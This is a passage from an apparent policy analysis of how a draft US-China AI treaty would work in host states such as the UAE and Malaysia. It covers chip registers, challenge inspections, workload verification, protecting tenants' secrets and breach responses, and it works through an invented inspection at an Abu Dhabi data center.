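| Count chips | Yes, if it uses its legal powers; Malaysia lacks a list of importers | Partly, from sales records | Yes, for machines it runs |
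| Admit inspectors | Yes, and only the host can consent | No | Can open doors and provide escorts |
| Check workloads | Not without the operator's records | Rarely | Partly, depending on who manages the software |
| Protect secrets | Can supervise inspectors and pass laws | Can restrict access to controlled technology | Can control logins and records |
| Respond to a breach | Can seize equipment or cut power | Can stop shipments and punish its own companies | Can cut off a tenant |

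#### Declaring sites and counting chips

Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to declare their clusters above a 16-chip limit. They think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. A host would therefore need its own records to find clusters just above the limit. Malaysia, which is still planning its disclosure law, would probably miss the deadline for many small sites.

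The register would include each chip's location, type and serial number where available, and hosts would update it every 90 days. The operator is best placed to compile the register, and the chip maker's sales records could reveal omissions. The United States also controls some chips before they reach a data center. According to Holland & Knight, factories and packaging companies need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorized list.

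The treaty's technical body would have to approve any transfer of chips, even within one country, and would need 14 days' notice. If G42 sold some of its servers to a Dubai bank, it might need permission from both the treaty body and BIS.

#### Admitting inspectors

Under the draft, a member with credible information about a violation could request a "challenge inspection". Once the council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from another member country could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host could reject individual inspectors and would face no more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

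The United States and China would both have to agree to every challenge inspection. Washington could therefore block an inspection of an American-run site in Abu Dhabi, even if the UAE wanted one to disprove allegations against it.

Host states have some practice admitting American officials for end-use checks, but none has published a standing promise to admit international inspectors to its data centers.

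#### Checking workloads

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could rerun random parts of a declared training run and check whether the results match. They could also compare the declared work with the chips' power use to look for undeclared computing. The operator could now supply some of the records needed for these checks, but a tenant that runs its own software may hold the rest.

The technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The most thorough devices for sampling data would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. G42's pilot monitoring system might provide useful experience, but it gives visibility to "US partners", and China would have little reason to trust it unless Chinese experts could examine it.

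Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner. The draft treaty would require hosts to protect employees who report violations, including from losing their visas. In the UAE, where much of the workforce is foreign, visa protection could matter as much as sensors for detecting violations.

#### Protecting secrets

Inspectors could analyze sensitive data in a secure room. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the side under inspection would control what left the room. This arrangement is harder when several companies share the site. A tenant would not want its model to leave the room and might not trust the operator or the host to control what is taken out.

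Some chips already have Confidential Computing, a feature that lets people run an agreed program on data without seeing the data. The UK AI Security Institute has tested it with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

#### Responding to a breach

An operator can probably stop a tenant fastest, by closing its account. Blocking replacement chips takes much longer to have an effect.

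Under the draft, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions against it. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a facility to stop the development of superintelligence. A host could therefore be attacked for something a foreign tenant did. After the Iranian strikes on data centers in 2026, Gulf governments would probably take that clause seriously.

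Scher and colleagues would also allow monitoring systems that let the council disable chips remotely. In a Johor data center, such a system would replace a possible American off switch with one under joint American and Chinese control. A state that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and either remove its large clusters or make them permanently unusable.

### An invented inspection in Abu Dhabi

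Suppose this draft is in force and the United States, China, the UAE, India and France have joined. An Emirati company owns 35,000 H100 chips in Abu Dhabi, and an American company runs them. An Indian software company rents 20,000 of the chips, and a French drug company rents the other 15,000. The chips came with security conditions like those BIS published in January 2025. This last detail is a guess, because the real conditions for Emirati companies are secret.

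#### The declaration

The UAE has 120 days to register the chips. The owner's purchase records show 35,000, but the operator counts 34,700 because it has removed 300 faulty ones. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, so the UAE must declare all 35,000 and find out where the 300 are. If it doesn't, chips removed during ordinary repairs could be mistaken for smuggled ones.

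Reporting what the servers are used for is harder because the operator knows which servers each tenant uses and how much power they draw, but the Indian company has the code and data that the treaty requires to be reported for training runs above 10^22 operations. The duty to report could fall on the UAE, the United States or India, because each has some jurisdiction over the run.

At peak speed, 20,000 H100s would pass 10^22 operations in about eight minutes, so almost any serious training run would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China. The UAE would be letting Chinese officials work in a data center full of American chips, even though the US security conditions are meant partly to keep the chips' benefits from China.

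#### The inspection

Now suppose China accuses the Indian company of a secret training run above 10^24 operations. The company's 20,000 chips could do that many operations in about 14 hours at peak speed. Even if the council had ordered an inspection the moment the run began, the run could have ended before the UAE's 24 hours were up. The inspectors would then have to rely on records of the run.

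American conditions could make it hard to admit a Chinese inspector. BIS's 2025 list barred unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the Chinese government. An escort might solve that problem, and inspectors in nuclear arms control have long worked with escorts. But American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export. The Federal Register notice of the UAE's new status eases this rule for Emirati nationals and some kinds of technology, but not for Chinese nationals. Letting an inspector look at a rack of servers probably would not count as sharing technology, but letting them study its technical documents might.

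The UAE could order the operator to cooperate, but it could not release an American company from American law. BIS would need to authorize treaty inspectors in advance, because it would be unlikely to process a license within 24 hours. The United States would have a strong reason to do this if it had joined the treaty. Otherwise, the operator might have to disobey either the UAE or the United States.

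The UAE may also not know who the tenants are, even if the server maker knows from the operator's customer checks. The UAE could fix this by requiring operators to keep customer records in the country and show them to inspectors.

The operator has promised both tenants confidentiality. The draft treaty cancels contract terms that would stop an individual from reporting a violation, but it does not release the operator from all its promises. Emirati law could require disclosure, though the Indian and French companies might have duties under their own countries' laws. The French company can also reasonably object to inspectors seeing its drug research because of another tenant's training run. The simplest solution would be to have tenants accept inspection in their contracts and to keep each tenant's traffic and logs separate.

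Finally, suppose the Indian company refuses to provide its code. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear cases. But the UAE is the state under inspection, even though the company that refused is Indian. If the technical body could not verify the work, the draft would require the operator to turn off the chips. The Emirati owner would lose income, and a shutdown of the whole site would also stop the French company's work.

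### Do American conditions prepare hosts for a treaty?

A future treaty could build on the American conditions. Hosts and operators are learning to check customers and account for chips, and Malaysia decided to collect data on chips and electricity while under American pressure. Nuclear inspections also began as a supplier's demand before the IAEA took over most of them. Baker and colleagues write that good verification could replace broad export bans, which would give hosts a reason to want verification.

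Host states have so far gained mostly experience with paperwork, and a treaty would also need officials who can inspect a data center and understand its records. Much of the information about the data centers now goes to suppliers, who have no duty to share it with the host. Malaysia's planned law would have to cover more kinds of chips to serve a treaty, and no site ever had to meet the most detailed security standards set by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

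Others could argue that the conditions lead hosts to see monitoring as a tool of American interests. The United States has changed the rules for chips already sold, favored its own companies and not opened its own data centers to foreign inspectors. It also raised the UAE's status partly for help in a war, so a host could conclude that friendship with Washington matters more than a record of controlling chips.

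The draft treaty would remove some of this unfairness, because it would also cover data centers in the United States and China. But it would give those two countries all the unfiltered information the technical body collects and make them the only initial decision-makers. Scher and colleagues warn that using different inspection methods at different sites could weaken the treaty if members thought this was unfair.

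Hosts that resent reporting to Washington might still support a treaty that gave them a vote in an AI agency, as many nuclear customers preferred the IAEA's inspectors to American ones. So far, hosts have mainly asked for easier access to chips and more information from the United States. Southeast Asian hosts have not publicly refused American checks, but this could reflect fear of losing supplies as well as acceptance.

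A third view is that hosts matter little, because a treaty would bind the leading AI states first. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead, and suggest starting with steps between the two. The newsletter amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, likewise argues that verification tools could let the two countries slow automated AI development without simply trusting each other. Washington could also use its authority over American companies to limit what they train in Abu Dhabi, without asking the UAE to pass a law.

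This position is strongest for an agreement about the two countries' own conduct. Their 2024 understanding on limiting AI's control over nuclear weapons, for example, required nothing from host states. It is unclear whether their recent talks on AI have covered data centers in third countries.

A limit on AI training would have to apply in host states too, because otherwise a company could move the work abroad, where 20,000 rented H100s would be enough to break the draft treaty's limit in less than a day. American and Chinese officials would both need the host's consent to inspect a data center there. If the data center were American-run, China would have little reason to accept American assurances in place of an inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another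 country's developers caught up.

Host states could also help enforce an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner's government left the treaty. The UAE or Malaysia, for example, could hold American and Chinese chips as a guarantee that both countries stay in. The host would need both governments' trust and enough control over the site to act against either country's companies.
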